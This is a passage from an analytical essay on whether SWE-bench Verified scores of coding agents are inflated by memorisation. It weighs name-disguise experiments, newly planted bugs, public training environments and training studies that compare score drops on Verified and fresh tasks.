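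Even a partial loss in performance from the disguise itself would change the conclusion. If the disguise ruins one in ten successful attempts on any code, familiar or not, it lowers the 46.8% success rate by 4.7 points, and memory and familiarity would explain only 6.5 points of the 11.2-point drop.

The count of actions is better evidence than the resolved rate because every task contributes to it, including the 91 that the model failed. The count rose 8% on fresh tasks and 76% on Verified, but project size could explain some of this large difference. The SWE-bench projects are very big, and strange names should make an agent search more in a big project than in a small one. Chen and colleagues note that the extra effort was greatest in old and widely used repositories, which they take as a sign of familiarity, but such repositories are often large as well.

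The disguised names would also make the code harder to read for someone who had never seen Django. A programmer can guess from the name `QuerySet` that the object is related to database queries, while `LedgerSuite` suggests bookkeeping. The fresh tasks partly control for this, because their projects have meaningful names too, but another experiment in the same paper casts some doubt on that control. On SWE-QA, a benchmark of questions about code, the disguise lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score from 70.35 to 65.71 out of 100 on three projects that aren't in SWE-bench, while DeepSeek lost only half a point. Either GPT-5.4-mini knew those projects as well, or the new names themselves hurt its performance.

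There could be an effect in the other direction, because the disguise leaves the code's structure and the issue's meaning intact, and a model that knows Django thoroughly might still recognise them. Any memory that survived the disguise should be counted in the 11.2 points, not the 18.3.

How the agents were run is another reason for caution. *SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a different paper with the same lead author, reports 69.6% for GPT-5.4-mini on Verified, also using mini-SWE-agent with a limit of 250 actions. That is nearly 23 points above the model's 46.8% in the SchrodingerRepo experiment, a gap twice the effect of the disguise. GPT-5.1 also scored lower in that experiment, with 44.6% against 69.8% in Vals AI's run. A difference in reasoning effort might explain these gaps, since GPT-5.4-mini averaged only 11 actions per task in the SchrodingerRepo experiment. An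 agent that explores so little has to rely on what it already knows. DeepSeek, which explored four times as much, lost the least. The same models might lose fewer points under the disguise at higher effort.

### New bugs in old files, and tasks in another format

*SWE-at-Scale* also includes a comparison missing from the four sets. To compare methods of creating tasks automatically, the team had language models insert new bugs into the files that the Verified fixes had changed. These tasks come from familiar projects in a familiar format, but nobody had written their solutions before. The team ran four models on these tasks, Verified and DeepSWE, using the same harness. The middle column below gives the range across three bug-writing models, all instructed to modify the existing code.

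| Model | Verified | New bugs in the same files | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91.8% | 75.2–79.9% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.6% | 35.8–56.0% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.0% | 51.6–59.1% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 97.0% | 64.0–66.8% | 58.7% |

Every model did worse on the new bugs than on the Verified tasks from the same files, as would be expected if the models had memorised the Verified tasks. The drop varies widely among models that score above 90% on Verified. DeepSeek lost 12 to 17 points, while GLM lost 35 to 42. Taken alone, GLM's larger drop would be a reason to suspect its Verified score.

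The ranking is the opposite on DeepSWE, where GLM has the smallest drop of the four, about 31 points, and DeepSeek drops 37. If GLM had learnt to do well only on Verified, it should not be the best of the group at DeepSWE's long feature requests in five languages.

The difficulty of the new bugs is also uncertain. GPT-5.4-mini scored between 16.8% and 56.0% on planted bugs, depending on which method and model wrote them, although all of them came from the Verified files. That range is wider than most of the score drops researchers want to explain. Putting new tasks in old files removes one difference between the sets, but researchers still have to match the sets for difficulty.

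Nobody appears to have published scores for one model on all four sets under one set-up. Two papers together cover the four sets for GPT-5.4-mini, but their scores can't be combined because their runs differ by 23 points on Verified. The model scored higher on DeepSWE (24.3%) than on the fresh SWE-rebench tasks (17.27%), but this is very unlikely to mean that building long features in five languages is easier than fixing Python bugs.

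### Public environments built like the benchmark

Practice in the SWE-bench format requires environments in that format, and anyone can download tens of thousands of them.

| Collection | Tasks | Projects | How the tasks arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 11 | Real fixes, with software set up by hand |
| SWE-smith | about 50,000 | 128 | Language models plant bugs in working code |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | 3,468 | Real fixes, mined automatically |
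| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 3,617 | Real fixes in 20 languages, mined automatically |
| OpenSWE | 45,320 | about 12,800 | Built automatically by a group of agents |

A task in any of these collections has the same parts as a SWE-bench task. SWE-smith reverses the usual order of work by starting from a version of a project that passes its tests, having a model introduce a fault, and using the tests that now fail as the check. Many tasks can share one installed copy of a project, so each takes less work to set up.

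The training tasks also resemble the benchmark in how they were filtered. Badertdinov and colleagues labelled the quality of SWE-rebench tasks with a model they trained on OpenAI's human annotations. For the second version, they used several language models as judges and checked them against human annotations of SWE-bench. They wanted to remove broken tasks, since an agent learns the wrong lesson from failing a task that nobody could solve. As a side effect, the remaining training tasks fit the idea of a good task used to select SWE-bench Verified.

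Benchmarks of fresh tasks are now used for training too. *SWE-at-Scale* trained its bug-writing model on real fixes from SWE-Gym, SWE-rebench, SWE-bench-Live and one other collection. It excluded every project that appears in SWE-bench Verified, which prevents overlap with that older benchmark, but it did not do the same for SWE-bench-Live, which is meant to test models on tasks that are new to them.

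Developers of commercial models also train on such environments. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward from each task's tests. Before training, the team ran the base model on the tasks and dropped those that were too hard or too easy for it. Training raised a small Qwen3 model's score on SWE-bench Multilingual from about 32% to 42.0%. The team then applied the method to its flagship model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified. This is direct evidence that at least one leading model family was trained on similar environments, but it isn't evidence of inflated scores, because the skill may carry over to other work.

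*daVinci-Env* offers some support for that possibility. Models trained on its OpenSWE environments also improved at general coding, mathematics and scientific questions. These results come from the environments' own builders, but training that taught only habits suited to one benchmark would be unlikely to help with mathematics.

### Training on known environments, then testing on both sets

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on. Researchers can avoid this problem by training an open model on a known collection and testing it before and after on both Verified and fresh tasks. Two teams at Nebius, the company behind SWE-rebench, have published results from such experiments.

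Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, started with Qwen2.5-72B, a general open model that resolved 11.4% of Verified. They selected 7,249 of the SWE-rebench tasks, leaving out unclear issues, unfair tests, large changes and any task whose tests gave different results over 50 repetitions. Training had two phases:

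- The model attempted each task ten times, and the team trained it to imitate its own 6,548 successful attempts. This mostly taught it to format its commands correctly, and its Verified score rose to 20.5%.
- Reinforcement learning followed for more than 100 rounds. In each round the model made ten attempts per task, and the algorithm scored each one against the average of the ten, with a penalty for taking too many steps.

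The final model resolved 39.0% of Verified. The fresh sets were SWE-rebench tasks from May and June 2025, which the model had never trained on. The published percentages are consistent with 40 tasks in the May set and 41 in the June set.

The other experiment, Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B* (2025), used imitation alone. A strong open model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, made 67,074 attempts at SWE-rebench tasks, of which 32,161 succeeded. Nebius trained two weaker Qwen3 models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters, on the successes. The training data excluded every Verified issue and every project that appears in Verified, so this training could not have taught the models the benchmark's answers or code. The fresh set was 49 tasks from September 2025. The table uses the runs with a limit of 100 turns.

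| Trained model | Verified, before and after | Fresh tasks, before and after | Drop before training | Drop after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, May tasks | 11.4% → 39.0% | 14.5% → 35.0% | −3.1 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, June tasks | 11.4% → 39.0% | 14.6% → 31.7% | −3.2 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, September tasks | 25.2% → 49.7% | 11.8% → 28.1% | 13.4 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, September tasks | 45.2% → 59.9% | 29.3% → 35.1% | 15.9 | 24.8 |

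Training on similar environments widened the drop in every row, by 7 to 11 points. In the two Qwen3 models, the training itself introduced no contamination. Qwen3-235B's drop was 25 points after training, but nearly 16 of those points existed before the training began, and the other 9 came from practice on bugs in other projects. A researcher who saw only the "after" scores might well blame the 25-point drop on memorised tasks.

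The widening is roughly the same size in all three models, but each measurement is imprecise. For Qwen3-30B, the gain on fresh tasks has a standard error of up to 8 points from the choice of tasks, which is as large as the widening. The two Qwen3 models also share the same 49 fresh tasks, so their results aren't independent evidence.

Whether the drop widened with training also depends on the scale. Qwen3-30B's drop on the fresh tasks shrank from 53% of its Verified score before training to 43% afterwards, but barely changed in log-odds, from 0.92 to 0.93. Qwen3-235B's drop grew on every scale, from 35% to 41% of its Verified score and from 0.69 to 1.02 in log-odds. A drop in points tends to grow when a model improves, because a higher score has further to fall on harder tasks. That alone could produce most of the widening in points.

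Comparison with other models supports this more innocent reading. In the same harness, Golubev and colleagues measured the March 2025 release of DeepSeek-V3, whose training is undisclosed, at 39.6% on Verified, 36.8% on the May tasks and 31.5% on the June tasks. Their own model, which was trained on SWE-rebench environments, had almost identical scores of 39.0%, 35.0% and 31.7%. In the Nebius experiment, Qwen3-Coder-30B, which the Qwen team trained specially for coding, scored 51.9% on Verified and 28.7% on the fresh tasks, against 49.7% and 28.1% for the Qwen3-30B model after imitation training. We therefore cannot tell from the size of the drop which model trained on what.

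DeepSeek's score dropped only 3 points on the May tasks and 8 on the June tasks in this experiment. The same release had dropped 18 points on the March and April tasks in the earlier SWE-rebench paper. Its training had not changed, so the difference must come from the tasks and the harness.

Much of what the models learnt carried over to fresh tasks. Qwen2.5-72B gained 27.6 points on Verified and about 19 on the fresh tasks, and Qwen3-30B gained 24.5 and 16.3. Qwen3-235B, which started higher, gained 14.7 and only 5.8. But the fresh tasks come from the same pipeline as the training tasks, so we can't tell from these gains whether the models' skill extends beyond this task format.

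Most training papers don't report even this much. *SERA* (2026) uses Verified for all its evaluations because it allows the widest comparison with other work. *SWE-MiniSandbox* also tested only on Verified, where training small models on 1,600 SWE-smith tasks raised one from 7.0% to 11.8%. Golubev and colleagues list eight other specialised agents, including one trained with R2E-Gym that rose from 7.0% to 34.4% and one trained with SWE-smith that rose from 14.3% to 40.2%. The list has no scores on fresh tasks, so readers can't tell how much of those gains would hold on them.

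### Training on one format and testing on others

The last row of the four-set table needs a training experiment that tests the model outside the format. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) come closest in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They work at Surge AI, a company that makes training data, and trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model, on 1,700 tasks from the company's collections. Of these, 1,000 follow the SWE-bench format, except that experts wrote each request from scratch. The other 700 are command-line jobs in the style of Terminal-Bench.

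The reward gives partial credit. An attempt that meets 3 of 12 hidden checks earns 0.25, but an attempt that breaks any test of existing behaviour earns zero. The team trained for about one pass over the tasks, chose in advance which version of the model to evaluate, and found no overlap between its training tasks and the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
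| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 |

SWE-Bench Pro gained the least, although its tasks match the 1,000 repository tasks most closely. This is the opposite of what we would expect if practice in a format mainly raised scores in that format. DeepSWE, which asks for larger features, gained more than twice as much, and the model's drop from Pro to DeepSWE narrowed from 29 points to 21. In the Nebius experiments, by contrast, training on SWE-bench-like environments widened the drop.

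The narrowing has several possible explanations. Pro leaves less room for improvement, partly because so many of its tasks are faulty. DeepSWE may also be closer to the training tasks than its larger features suggest. In both DeepSWE and the training tasks, a person wrote each request specially, and the agent ran in the same kind of minimal loop. Each benchmark was run only once, and the "before" figure for DeepSWE comes from the public leaderboard. The team's own run of the untrained model scored 26.5%, which would make the gain 17 points, and run-to-run differences of 4 or 5 points are normal on 113 tasks. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in showing that its tasks teach general skills.

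The agents' behaviour gives some independent support. When the untrained model failed a DeepSWE task, its median attempt still passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. Mehta and colleagues read pairs of attempts on tasks that only the trained model solved. The untrained model had skipped a stated requirement, tested only the cases its own code already handled, broken something that worked, or relied on an assumption it never checked. The trained model avoided these mistakes and finished DeepSWE tasks in a median of 98 steps, down from 150. Careful checking is useful on almost any programming job, so a benchmark gain that comes from it isn't inflation.

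The six benchmarks did not include Verified, so the experiment doesn't measure the drop from Verified for a model with known training. Earlier work by the same group suggests that a higher score in the SWE-bench format isn't necessarily a sign of practice in it. The group trained a model on long office tasks that used many tools and included no software engineering, and its SWE-Bench Pro score rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. Kimi K2.7 Code gained slightly less on Pro after training on 1,000 repository tasks.
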